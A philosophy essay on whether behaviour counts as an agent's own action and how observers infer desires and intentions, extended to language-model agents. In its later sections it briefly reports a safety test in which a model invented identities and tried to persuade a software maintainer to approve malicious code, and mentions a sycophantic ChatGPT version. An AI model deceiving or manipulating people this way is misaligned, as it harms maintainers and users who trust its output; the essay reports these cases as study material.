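In *Shmagency Revisited* (2011), Enoch argues that the norms constitutive of agency, if there are any, may be as arbitrary as the desires we happen to have. Being unable to escape something doesn't give it authority. Silverstein observes that if he were falling from a great height and couldn't stop, it would be pointless to ask whether he should be falling. According to Silverstein, Enoch also thinks that the question "Why should I be an agent rather than a shmagent?" makes sense on its face, which is some evidence against any theory on which it is meaningless. But Silverstein adds that, on Enoch's view, constitutivists could still try to explain what it is for something to be a reason, instead of giving people a reason to be agents.

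Philosophers still disagree about whether this solution works. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons even if nobody had a reason to be an agent. Leffler (2019) thinks that nobody has answered the objection, because the standard reply overlooks shmagents who are outside agency when they consider whether to become agents.

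Whether such a shmagent is possible seems to depend on how much a theory requires of an agent. If an agent only has to be able to consider reasons and act on them, it is hard to imagine anyone who lacks this ability and still asks for a reason, but so modest a requirement probably supports very little morality. More would follow if an agent had to aim at the kind of unity that only the moral law provides. But it is easy to imagine someone who reasons perfectly well without that aim, and Cohen's Mafioso is close to being such a person.

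### How much unity does an action need?

Enoch and his critics disagree about the authority of certain norms, which is a separate question from whether the woman's drinking was her own action. If Enoch is right and she has no reason to be an agent, she may still be one, and she still drank the wine. If constitutivists are right, the principles of practical reason bind her simply because she is an agent. They also bind the climber, but that doesn't make it his action when his hands slip, since a norm can apply to someone even if some of what happens in his body isn't something he does.

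The dispute does bear on attribution in one way, since it raises the question of whether action requires the aim of constituting oneself. Enoch says that the behaviour of a shmagent, who lacks this aim, would be very similar to action. Silverstein replies that if the aim is what makes someone an agent, a shmagent would be more like Frankfurt's wanton, or a squirrel. But if a shmagent could plan a party, explain why he was opening another bottle, and put it away when a guest objected, we would surely say that he had opened the bottle, and we might praise or blame him for it. If he could do all this without aiming to constitute himself, that aim isn't necessary for action. Silverstein can fairly say that Enoch promised not to dispute the constitutivists' account of action, but anyone else who wants to know what makes an action someone's own has good reason not to make the same promise.

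If a movement counted as an agent's own action only when her values, judgements and desires agreed, most people's movements would fail to count much of the time, since people often want things they think they shouldn't have. More plausibly, action requires only that what a person wants and what she perceives work together to guide what she does. The woman at the party meets this requirement when she reaches for the wine, steers it past her friend's elbow and takes a sip.

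For her drinking to express her as well, something she treats as a reason has to help explain it, but the drinking need not fit with the rest of what she values. When she gives in, she treats relief from the craving as a reason to drink, and this helps explain why she does. The drinking is therefore attributable to her, though we learn less about her from it than we would from a considered decision. The resolution is also hers, and it explains why she reproaches herself the next morning.

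This suggests that being an agent involves several abilities, rather than a single one that people have or lack. *Kantian constitutivism and the limits of agency* recommends that followers of Korsgaard speak of several capacities, each with its own function, instead of one unified capacity for rational agency. We could then say that the woman's self-control failed while her ability to guide her hand and to understand what she was doing worked as usual. If those had failed too, so that the glass reached her lips whatever she wanted or noticed, she would be no more responsible than when her friend stumbled against her.

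## How can an observer tell which desires, values and intentions a system has?

Each version of the party scene described what was going on in the woman's mind, and this determined whether the drinking was her action and how far it expressed her. At a real party, her friends would have to work out what she wanted from what she said and did. Applying these theories to an animal or a computer program is harder still, because an animal can't explain itself and a program's statements about itself may be unreliable.

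### Interpreting a stranger

In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Davidson imagines an interpreter who knows nothing about a speaker's language or beliefs, but can find out which sentences the speaker, Kurt, holds true and in what circumstances. The interpreter notices that Kurt holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining nearby. This suggests that the sentence means that it is raining, but only if Kurt is usually right about the weather. If he were usually wrong, the sentence might mean that it is dry.

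So the interpreter needs to know Kurt's beliefs to work out what his words mean, and needs to know what his words mean to work out his beliefs. Davidson's solution, known as the principle of charity, is to assume that Kurt is mostly right and consistent, as far as the interpreter can judge. The principle allows for mistakes. If a ketch sails past and a friend admires the "yawl", she may have misjudged where the mast is, or she may use the word differently from us. We choose whichever explanation fits better with the rest of what she says.

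Similarly, an observer can't tell what someone wants from his behavior without assuming something about what he believes. A man who takes an umbrella when he goes out may want to stay dry and believe that it will rain. Or he may want to get wet and believe that umbrellas attract rain. Either pair would explain what he does, and we accept the first because we assume he knows roughly what other people know about umbrellas.

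Davidson thinks that if we interpreted someone as having mostly false and inconsistent beliefs, we would have no good reason to think we had identified any beliefs at all. He therefore doesn't regard charity as a hypothesis about people that might turn out to be false. This is convincing as a point about how interpreters must proceed. Davidson also holds the much more controversial view that there is nothing more to a person's beliefs than what a fully informed interpreter could learn about them.

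### Useful descriptions and inner states

Daniel Dennett extended a similar idea to things that don't speak. We can predict what a chess program will do from the physics of its circuits or from its design, but it is usually easier to treat it as wanting to win, believing that its queen is in danger, and doing what is sensible given both. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. Ward (2025) explains in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* that Dennett counts anything whose behaviour we can explain or predict this way as an intentional system. "Intentional" here is a technical term meaning "about something".

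A description of a system can be useful without being true. Ward distinguishes two views about what makes it true that an artificial system believes something. Dispositionalists say that it depends on how the system is disposed to act, and representationalists say that the system must have certain internal representations. They disagree about Ned Block's example of a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length. The machine could be disposed to talk like an intelligent person, but it only looks up the next line. Most people who hear how it works conclude that it doesn't understand what it is saying, which suggests that what happens inside matters.

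In his defence, Dennett argues that attitudes are real patterns in behaviour that an observer can miss. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's body from physics alone, including the exact motions by which she places an order. But they would miss the fact that she could have placed the same order by telephone, by letter or by nodding at a colleague, because these methods have nothing in common physically.

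This shows that a description in terms of beliefs and desires can capture something that physics leaves out, but not that only one such description fits. Davidson and Dennett both accepted some indeterminacy, in that more than one description can fit, just as one temperature can be both 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The indeterminacy would be much more troubling if a person's behaviour fitted both the hypothesis that she loves her children and the hypothesis that she hates them.

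### An agent that always turns left

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer can't tell what an agent wants from its behaviour alone. They were writing about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer observes what people do and infers a reward function. This function assigns a number to each action in each situation according to how much the person wants it. Most of these methods assume that people choose the best action, perhaps with some random error. But people also make systematic mistakes, so the computer has to infer how they choose as well as what they want.

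Armstrong and Mindermann call whatever leads from a person's reward function to her behaviour her planner. It includes her reasoning, her biases and her bad habits. If p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy, meaning a complete rule for what she does in every situation, then

> p(R) = π.

The observer sees only π. Suppose an agent comes to a series of junctions and turns left at every one. At least three pairs of planner and reward function produce this policy:

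| Reading | Reward for left | Reward for right | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, wants left | 1 | 0 | picks the action with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational, wants right | −1 | 0 | picks the action with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | picks left whatever the rewards are |

On the second reading, the agent strongly prefers to turn right but chooses wrongly every time. On the third, it has no preference and turns left anyway. Other readings are possible too, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and turns left. The agent could therefore have any desire, such as a desire to visit Paris, and still turn left.

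Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy, π, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise. So watching for longer, or putting food to the right of the next junction, would not settle the matter. If the agent would turn right for food, that is already part of π, and we can construct the same three readings for the more complicated policy.

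### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists face a similar problem whenever several theories fit the data, and they often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them both. They argue that choosing the simplest pair will not give us the right one.

Whatever planner and reward function really explain the woman's behaviour, a short program can apply the planner to the reward function to obtain her policy. A few more lines can turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs, such as the one that rewards her for doing whatever the policy prescribes. So no pair that fits her behaviour can be much simpler than these. Simplicity also fails to separate any pair from its opposite, because negating both the planner and the reward function leaves her behaviour the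 same and adds almost nothing to the program. For the agent that always turns left, incidental features of the programming language determine which reading is shortest.

The sensible reading of a human being is probably much longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify when people make mistakes and how large those mistakes are. Armstrong and Mindermann support this conjecture with evidence that people disagree about what is rational and with examples of bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reward function that counts every purchase as correct needs no information about the size of this bias.

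They also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting the program's running time doesn't help, nor does limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude the three readings in the table, but one could build others that meet this requirement and are no more sensible.

Charity does better than simplicity because it excludes the anti-rational reading. Davidson could say that we don't have to refute the possibility of an agent that gets everything wrong by its own standards, since such a reading gives us no reason to talk about its wants at all. But charity taken too far leads to the rational reading, on which the agent wants exactly what it does at every moment. On this reading, in January the woman with the wine wanted to resolve to stop drinking, at the party she wanted to break the resolution, and the next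 morning she wanted to reproach herself. She would never have acted against her own judgement, and there would be no difference between the craving and the decision. To recognise weakness of will, an interpreter has to know how much irrationality to allow, and her behaviour doesn't determine that.

Cases of manipulation are ambiguous in the same way. Suppose someone hypnotises the woman and she drinks. We could say that she still wants to be sober and hypnosis has interfered with her pursuit of sobriety, or that she is perfectly rational and has always wanted to drink when hypnotised. Watson needed to explain why such conduct isn't the victim's own, and any such explanation presupposes the first description.

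People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being foolish. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we share "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational, and that we did not learn these from observation alone. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong gives an informal version of the result, arguing that a machine can't learn people's biases and rewards simultaneously without further assumptions.

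### Looking inside

An observer who could see how an agent reaches its decisions might have more evidence of what it wants. In an example from an appendix by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a full house. She loses only if Bob holds a pair of tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and have calculated that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and have judged from his manner that he holds the tens.

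If Alice were a program, we could read her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. These programs make the same move for different reasons. But we can tell their reasons apart only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" represents the chance of winning. A programmer could attach the label to anything. If the variable represented the chance of losing, calling when it was high would be a way of throwing the game.

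Programmers once built many artificial agents with explicit lists of beliefs, desires and intentions. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) observe in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* that an observer can read such an agent's intentions from its code, whereas agents produced by machine learning contain no such list. Alice's case suggests that even the older programs needed some interpretation. Looking inside an agent gives the interpreter more evidence, but something still has to connect the inner states with what they are about.

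### Ku's MetaEthical.AI

June Ku's *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019) describes a program that would take complete causal models of the world and of people's brains, work out what those people value on reflection, and give the result to an AI as its goal. Ku wrote the theory as computer code to make it precise.

The program's first task is to choose, for each brain, the decision algorithm that the brain implements. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* lists the conditions:

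- The algorithm must mirror the brain's causal structure. We can translate a brain state into beliefs and preferences and let the algorithm calculate the decision, or we can let the brain run and translate the outcome. Both routes must always give the same decision.
- It should compress the brain's workings, so that describing the brain in terms of beliefs and preferences is much shorter than describing it neuron by neuron.
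- It should be charitable. The beliefs it attributes should be coherent, and the person should pursue her ends by sensible means.
- It should be ambitious, explaining as much of what happens in the brain as it can.

We can apply these conditions together to the agent that always turns left. Suppose it is a toy car with its wheels fixed at an angle. The indifferent reading is then the best of the three, because nothing in the car corresponds to an algorithm that compares the rewards of left and right. If the agent instead has a brain that represents both roads and compares them, the indifferent reading doesn't explain that comparison. The rational and anti-rational readings both mirror it, since we can relabel every "better" as "worse" and have the planner choose the worst. We then have to use charity to choose between them, and it favours the rational reading.

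This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, because Ku has more evidence than they allow the observer, and charity is one of their normative assumptions. Someone must also decide how much compression to give up for more charity. A slightly longer description might make the woman look much more sensible, and no fact about her brain determines whether the extra length is justified.

The program's second task is to work out what the person would value if she met her own standards better. People decide what to value and how to make decisions, as well as what to do, and Ku thinks they have higher-order standards for these decisions. Suppose the woman thinks she should not trust the judgements she makes about wine with a glass in front of her. The program would simulate many ways her thinking might develop and give more weight to those that satisfied such standards. It would discount changes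 in her values that came from elsewhere, such as noise or mere association, which Ku calls distortions. It would then combine the values of different people into one goal.

Like Street's constructivism, this part of the proposal holds that a person's values follow from her own standpoint. Ku largely rejects the idea that norms are universal to all agents, but expects human standards to overlap because of our shared evolutionary history. Street starts with judgements about reasons and asks what follows from them, whereas Ku starts with a physical brain and so has to explain what makes it true that someone has those judgements.

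Ku assumes unlimited computation and a complete low-level causal model of the world and of adult human brains. Readers objected that the proposal was unworkable in practice, and one expected the code to require calculations that nobody knows how to do. Ku answered that everything in the code should be computable, except for a measure of complexity that could be approximated, though it might take an astronomical amount of time. Ku had written automated tests for about 42 per cent of the procedures, mostly the easier ones. We could still use an impractical theory to work out what a practical method should approximate, but it would not help anyone at the party, and we can't check its results for even one person.

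Another reader asked how the program could tell distortions from values, since the same tendency may be a bias in one person and a taste in another. Ku answers that a change in someone's values is a distortion if it isn't governed by meeting her higher-order standards. A standard that she rejects on reflection is not itself a distortion, but is more like a reason that other reasons outweigh. This definition is clear, but it raises Watson's question to Frankfurt again. If the woman's standard about judging wine conflicts with her standard that she should not be so hard on herself, we need a reason to let one govern the other. Ku says that we can evaluate a standard only by invoking other standards or that standard itself.

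An observer must also work out what the brain's states are about. A metal strip that bends as a room warms can switch on a heater or an air conditioner, depending on the wiring. The strip behaves the same way in both cases, so it seems we can't discover the thermostat's goal by examining only the strip. Ku holds that the simplest systems refer only to their own sensory states, and that a brain refers to the outside world when we can explain its workings better by attributing to it thoughts such as "the cause of this sensation". That may be right about people, who reason about causes. Ku's view also means that the thermostat has no goal about the room's temperature, and some of Dennett's followers would disagree.

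### Guaranteeing the outcome another way

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) try to define intention narrowly enough to test for it. They define the intention with which somebody acts, as when a man walks to the barber's to get a haircut. Their definition doesn't cover commitments about the future, such as the woman's resolution.

On their account, an agent intends an outcome if it would have no reason left for the act once some other action was certain to bring about the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would leave the garage alone if the insurers were going to pay him anyway, so he intended to get the money. But he would still start the fire if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy it, although he foresaw that he would.

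The full definition compares the agent's policy with an alternative under which certain outcomes are made to happen exactly as they would have under the agent's policy. The agent intended those outcomes if the alternative is then at least as good by the agent's own standards, and if making only some of them happen this way would not have been enough.

Ward and colleagues illustrate this with an algorithm that recommends videos. Half of its users prefer comedy and half prefer drama. A user watches a video if it matches their preference or is addictive, and the algorithm gets 1 if the user watches and 0 if not. Showing everyone addictive videos therefore scores 1 on average. Compare this with showing everyone comedy, which scores

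> 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

If the drama lovers were going to watch in any case, showing comedy would also score 1, and the algorithm would have no reason to prefer addictive videos. So it intentionally causes the drama lovers to watch. Comparing its choice with showing everyone drama gives the same result for the comedy lovers. But if a user falls asleep with the app running, the algorithm does not intend that user to "watch", because the user would have done so whatever it showed.

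Agents often act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Ward and colleagues' definition of intention allows for this by letting a set of outcomes be intended together. This causes a problem in Davidson's case of Larry, who wants both a haircut and a soda but goes to Gus only for the haircut. Suppose the haircut is worth 3 to him, the soda is worth 2, and the walk is worth -1. Going is then worth 4, and staying at home is worth 0. If he could have the haircut at home, staying would be worth 3, still less than 4. Staying would be at least as good as going only if he could have both at home. The definition therefore implies that he intended to get both, though he went only for the haircut.

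A defender of the definition might say that if the soda played no part in Larry's decision, we should leave it out of the calculation. That gives the right answer, but we could then apply the definition only if we already knew which of his desires moved him to act. Davidson's Challenge was to explain what it is for a desire to move someone to act.

All of this requires knowing what the agent believes and wants. To avoid that, the same researchers offer a behavioural version, in which an observer makes the outcome certain and sees whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always does the best thing available, however its circumstances change, and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so. They applied the behavioural version to a program that had learned a video game in which the player collects a coin at the right-hand end of each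 level. When other researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it went on to the end of the level as before, so getting the coin had not been its intention. A program that had trained with coins in many places did change course.

They also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. When they instructed it to make the user say "banana", it dropped hints until the user said the word, and kept hinting if the user said "apple" instead. In another case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. The researchers suggest two other explanations. GPT-4's beliefs may have changed, because it didn't recognise what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Or it may have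 known all along, and the new wording may have changed the weight it gave to its goals, making it care more about avoiding harm. The refusal fits both explanations, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again.

### The intention quotient

Cano Córdoba and colleagues measure intention without asking what the agent would do if the outcome were certain. They model the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads to each new situation. For a given outcome, they calculate the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy could give it. The difference between these is the agent's scope of agency. The intention quotient shows where the agent's own policy falls between them:

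> quotient = (agent's probability − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest).

Suppose a car could make the probability of hitting a pedestrian as low as 0.2 or as high as 0.8, and its actual driving makes it 0.7. Its scope of agency is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and its quotient is (0.7 − 0.2) ÷ 0.6, or about 0.83. In their case study, Cano Córdoba and colleagues count a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention if the scope of agency is at least 0.5. If the road were so icy that the probability could only vary between 0.45 and 0.55, a car at 0.54 would have a higher quotient, 0.9, but a scope of only 0.1. It could hardly have affected the outcome, so we would learn little from what it did.

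In their case study, a simulated car hits a pedestrian on a slippery road after a parked truck has blocked its view. The quotient for the whole sequence of events was 0.73, but the scope of agency was only 0.18, too low to support a conclusion. The researchers then varied how slippery the road was, how cautious the pedestrian was, and whether the truck was there. Over 21 scenarios, the quotient rose to 0.84 and the scope to 0.50, and they concluded there was evidence that the car meant to hit the pedestrian. A second car's quotient stayed near 0.53 after 100 scenarios, which left the question open. A third car had a quotient of 0.14, which they counted as evidence that it did not mean to hit the pedestrian.

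The quotient is only evidence of intention. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't include the agent's beliefs, and Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, adds that an agent acting at random might show the same behaviour by chance. A more serious difficulty is that the quotient can't distinguish what an agent aims at from what it merely brings about. Suppose that burning down the garage gives Bob a 0.9 chance of destroying Alice's car, and that he has no other way of damaging it. The lowest probability he can give the car's destruction is 0 and the highest is 0.9, so his quotient is 1 when he starts the fire, even though he doesn't care about the car. Ward and colleagues' definition is clearly better in this respect.

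The quotient also depends on the assumption that agents tend to get what they want. A car that wanted to avoid pedestrians but always chose the worst means of doing so would score 1. The researchers acknowledge relying on something like the principle of charity, and say that by building a model of what the agent knows, they side with those who think an interpreter needs such a principle.

### Back to the climber

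Davidson's climber wanted to be rid of the man on his rope, and this so unnerved him that his hands went slack. Ward and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which Louis is driving to kill his uncle. He is so nervous that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. They say that Louis didn't intend this because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. That is true, but Louis had also lost control of the car. Suppose he recognises his uncle, and the thought of running him over makes his hands shake until he loses control. He still doesn't kill his uncle intentionally, and ignorance can no longer explain why.

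In this version, the definition implies that Louis intended his uncle's death if we model the swerve as his decision, but not if we model it as something that happened to him. To choose between these models, we must already know whether the swerve was something he did, which is the question we wanted to answer. The quotient depends on the same choice because it treats every action in the policy as one that the agent selected.

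The definition does better with the man whose shot misses and stampedes a herd of pigs, which trample his victim. He doesn't expect the stampede, so in his own model of the world the victim survives if the bullet misses. Under the definition, he therefore doesn't intentionally cause the death that actually occurs. The quotient doesn't distinguish death by bullet from death by trampling, because it adds up all the ways the victim could die.

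The behavioural test can even give the wrong answer about the climber. Suppose he learns that the rope is about to snap and that his partner will fall whatever he does. The thought of letting go no longer occurs to him, he isn't frightened, and his hands stay firm. His behaviour changes when the outcome becomes certain, so the test implies that he intended to drop his partner. Ward and colleagues could reply that the test is reliable only for agents that respond sensibly to a wide range of changes, and the frightened climber doesn't. His hands would have gone slack even if he had tied the rope to his own hips. This reply is fair, but it relies on the sensitivity that Peacocke, Bishop and Smith required of actions, so it faces the same problem with the neurophysiologist, who makes the patient's arm move exactly as she intends.

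## Can the output of an artificial system be its own action?

Formal definitions of intention assume that we already know which events are an agent's decisions. For a nervous driver, we know to check whether he turned the wheel or his hands slipped. A language model, which has no hands, produces text that other software may display as a sentence, pass to a tool such as an email program, or convert into a robot's motion. Any of these events could be the model's counterpart to a person's arm rising.

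*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how a language model produces text. The model is a large network of artificial neurons that takes in some text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). A sampling procedure picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers first train the network to predict text, then train it to behave like a helpful assistant, partly by favouring responses that people rank highly.

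### Which system is the agent?

Suppose a firm lets an AI agent handle its correspondence, and an email goes out cancelling an order for chairs. ("AI agent" is the industry's name for a language model that can use tools, whether or not it is an agent in the philosophical sense.) If something other than a person cancelled the order, what was it?

The trained network is an obvious candidate for the agent, but the same network may be running thousands of conversations at once. It may cancel an order for one firm while confirming an order for another, and neither leaves any trace in the network. By itself, the network also only computes probabilities and can't send anything.

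Another candidate is the character that developers have trained the network to present, such as a courteous and honest assistant. This character may be fairly stable, so it appeals to anyone who thinks that actions express an agent's values. But it is a pattern that many conversations share. It might help to explain the email without being the agent that produced it, just as a woman's considerateness helps to explain why she telephones a sick friend.

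A single running conversation is a more promising candidate, because it contains the information about these chairs and this supplier. But it needs the email program to reach the supplier, and perhaps a file of notes to keep track of the task. Adding these gives us the last candidate, the network together with its surrounding software.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, find it hard to say what the system is, because the input is only data, the network blindly transforms it, and the hardware runs the same way whatever it computes. Christian List (2025) addresses a similar question in *Can AI systems have free will?* He says that free will would belong to the AI system as a whole and not to the computer that implements it, just as we say that a person, not her brain, makes a choice.

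List's answer suits the email. Whatever cancelled the order must have had both information about the supplier and a way to reach him, so the best candidate for the agent is the network with its software, while it works on this task. If the sampling procedure is part of the agent, a random slip in sampling happens within the agent, whereas it would come from outside, like a nudge from a friend's elbow, if the network alone were the agent.

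### List's three conditions

List holds that an AI system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions. It must be an intentional agent, which pursues goals based on states such as beliefs and desires. It must have alternative possibilities to choose from. And it must have causal control, so that its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does. Anything with free will can presumably act, so if List's argument works, some artificial systems act.

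List tests for these conditions with a revised version of Dennett's intentional stance, because he thinks Dennett's version makes agency depend too much on the observer. In his view, if we need to attribute beliefs and desires to a system to explain it, that is evidence that the system is an agent but isn't what makes it one, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself.

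Language models give some evidence of this sort. List cites Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that individual neurons in such models reliably encode positions in space and time, and Levinstein and Herrmann's argument that accurate beliefs might help a model predict text. But a model may answer the same question differently when a user rewords it, which casts doubt on whether it has a stable belief.

The second condition looks harder to meet because a computer program can be deterministic, meaning that its exact state allows only one next step. List replies that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the system. A single state described in terms of beliefs and goals corresponds to many exact states of the circuits. Some of these exact states may lead to cancelling the chairs and others to keeping them, so both outcomes are possible given the system's beliefs and goals. A tossed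 coin also has two possible outcomes if we describe it coarsely enough, but it fails the first condition.

Causal control requires two things to be true of the mental state that we cite as the cause:

1. Without that state, the agent would not have performed the action.
2. With that state, the agent would also have performed it in other similar circumstances.

Davidson's climber could meet List's third condition. If he had not wanted to be rid of the other man, his hands would not have gone slack, and in similar circumstances the same wish might well have unnerved him again. So the condition doesn't exclude deviant causal chains, and List would need to add something like Frankfurt's idea of guidance.

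List doesn't want to attribute free will to thermostats or chess computers. He says we can explain a chess computer without mentioning choice, by giving a rule that determines each board position from the one before. But such a rule exists for every deterministic program, and nobody could use it in practice to predict a strong chess program's moves. List allows that a system may have free will if it is so complex that explaining it without beliefs and goals is infeasible. A strong chess program seems to meet that standard. He could accept this, since he thinks free will may come in degrees, and a program that can only choose chess moves would have very little of it.

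### More and less of an agent

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a paper they updated in July 2026, also prefer degrees. They describe seven capacities that a system can have to different extents:

- representing its surroundings, itself and the things it could do
- having goals and directing its resources towards them
- expecting some of its options to serve those goals better than others
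- selecting and starting behaviour on that basis
- planning a sequence of steps and monitoring its progress
- learning when the results differ from what it expected
- doing all this without outside control.

A sponge larva can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place to settle on a reef. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that it is an agent with a low profile. A grain of sand in the same current might follow a similar path without being an agent. Frankfurt draws the same contrast between a spider that walks and one whose legs someone moves with strings.

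Today's AI agents score much higher. An agent asked to buy a cinema ticket might look up the showings, read reviews and take account of what its user liked before. But people still set most of its goals, and it chooses only the means. Chai and Railton also say that chatbots lack a unified self, so their supportive manner is a shallow simulation of support.

*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie 2026) lists the five dimensions of Leonard Dung's account of agency as goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. According to Millière and Buckner, Dung judged in 2024 that language models pursue goals but have little autonomy, since they wait for prompts, and little efficacy, since they can't directly affect the physical world. That judgment fits a chatbot better than a system with tools. Fourie describes a test by the United Kingdom's AI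 Security Institute in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 researched the maintainers of a piece of software, invented several identities, and tried to persuade one of the maintainers to approve malicious code. This took a good deal of planning and could have had considerable effects.

Patrick Butlin's proposal, which Millière and Buckner also report, distinguishes being an agent from having desires. A system is an agent if it can learn to select outputs because they help it reach a goal over several steps, and many systems built on language models arguably can. To have desires, it must also use its goals in practical reasoning and have acquired a coherent set of them through learning. Most such systems have not done this. On this view, the email could be the action of an agent without desires. Davidson would not have found this as strange as it sounds, because his broad class of "pro attitudes"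 might include a goal that someone else assigned.

All these scales rate systems rather than individual outputs. A system might score highly on every scale, yet an email could still go out in its name without the system having done anything to produce it, just as a competent adult's arm can move because someone bumped it.

### Is sampling a way of choosing?

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models are not agents of the kind we can hold responsible:

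1. Only an agent that can commit itself to what it does can be morally responsible.
2. Such an agent needs states that mean something to it, and must be able to take its actions as its own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that responsibility requires.
4. Language models have no such states and can't take their outputs as their own.
5. So language models are not morally responsible.

The second premise relies on a distinction between intrinsic and derived intentionality, where intentionality means being about something. A thermometer's reading has derived intentionality, since it is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. When someone thinks there is a dog in the yard, her thought is about a dog whether or not anyone interprets her, so its intentionality is intrinsic.

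Keshet supports the fourth premise by describing how a model produces text. The network assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and a sampling procedure draws from them. Random sampling makes the output vary, but it doesn't make anyone the author of that output. Models that write out their reasoning before answering only draw more tokens in the same way. A model may generate the claim that people ought to keep their promises in one conversation and a justification for breaking one in another, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding.

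Keshet is right that a random draw is not a choice. But an operator can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, so if the system chooses anything, the choice lies in whatever makes some tokens more probable than others. Keshet says that this is only statistical association, but Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy" of inferring that a network does nothing but predict tokens from the fact that developers trained it to predict them. Keshet also says that sampling plays no part in training, which is true only of the first stage. When developers train a model with rewards, it generates its own text, and the rewards change what it tends to write later. Its outputs then depend partly on how well earlier outputs served some goal, as Butlin's criterion requires.

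Functionalists think that a state's causal role makes it the mental state it is. Keshet answers that two systems could turn the same inputs into the same outputs without both having states that mean anything to them. Block's machine with its stored replies shows that this is a good answer to someone who looks only at behaviour, but functionalists also care about what happens between input and output. If some state of the network tracks whether the chairs will be late, and the system changes its arrangements whenever that state changes, then the state has a use within the system, unlike the thermometer's reading, which has no use within the thermometer. Keshet could insist that the state still means nothing to the system, but then it becomes doubtful that acting requires such meaning, unless spiders have it too.

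In any case, his conclusion concerns responsibility, so one could accept every premise and still think that the system cancelled the order, in the sense that a spider walks across a table. The example about promises counts more heavily against attributing the cancellation to the system in the full sense, because if a system's stance on a subject depends on who is asking, there is little of a stance for its conduct to express.

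### Bacteria and automata

Barandiaran and Almendros set three conditions for autonomous agency. The agent must produce or sustain itself as something distinct from its surroundings. Its need to survive must make some things good and others bad for it. And it must regulate its interactions with its environment according to these norms, so that it is the source of what it does. Even a bacterium meets these conditions, because it builds its own membrane and swims towards the sugar it needs.

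Barandiaran and Almendros argue that ChatGPT fails the first two conditions. Other people build and maintain it, and it has nothing to lose. Its developers chose the measure of error that shaped it, and it doesn't notice mistakes until somebody asks about them. It comes closer to meeting the third condition when software lets it plan, take notes and use tools, because it can then partly determine its own later inputs. They conclude that ChatGPT performs operations, which an observer can describe as serving an end, but not actions, whose purpose comes from the agent. They concede that functionalists would find it hard to deny that such systems are agents.

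This account doesn't mention intentions, yet it explains very well what the spider loses when the boy moves its legs with strings. But two robots with the same program could walk around a house looking for dust, one repairing its own legs and finding its own electricity, the other relying on its owner for both. It is hard to believe that only the first robot moves its legs. Barandiaran and Almendros might reply that the second robot's search for dust serves only its owner, and that nothing is at stake for the robot itself. That would be a reason to deny that the robot has interests, or perhaps that it values anything, but a creature can do something that doesn't benefit it.

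### A law of its own

Chakraborty and Bhuyan raise a different, Kantian objection in *Can artificial intelligence be a Kantian moral agent?* (2023). In Kant's ethics, a moral agent makes her maxim into a universal law and acts on it against the pull of her inclinations. An AI system has no inclinations, they argue, so it never has to choose between inclination and duty and therefore has no will. Thomas Powers had concluded nearly the opposite, that a machine could be a good Kantian agent because it would never suffer from weakness of will.

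Kant thought that a holy will, which nothing tempts, would still be a will, though the moral law would not be a command for it because it would obey anyway. So a system without inclinations might not have duties as we do, but it doesn't follow that it has no will. It also isn't clear that AI systems are so single-minded. Chai and Railton mention a version of ChatGPT that grew so agreeable that it became less useful, which suggests that training can pull a system in more than one direction.

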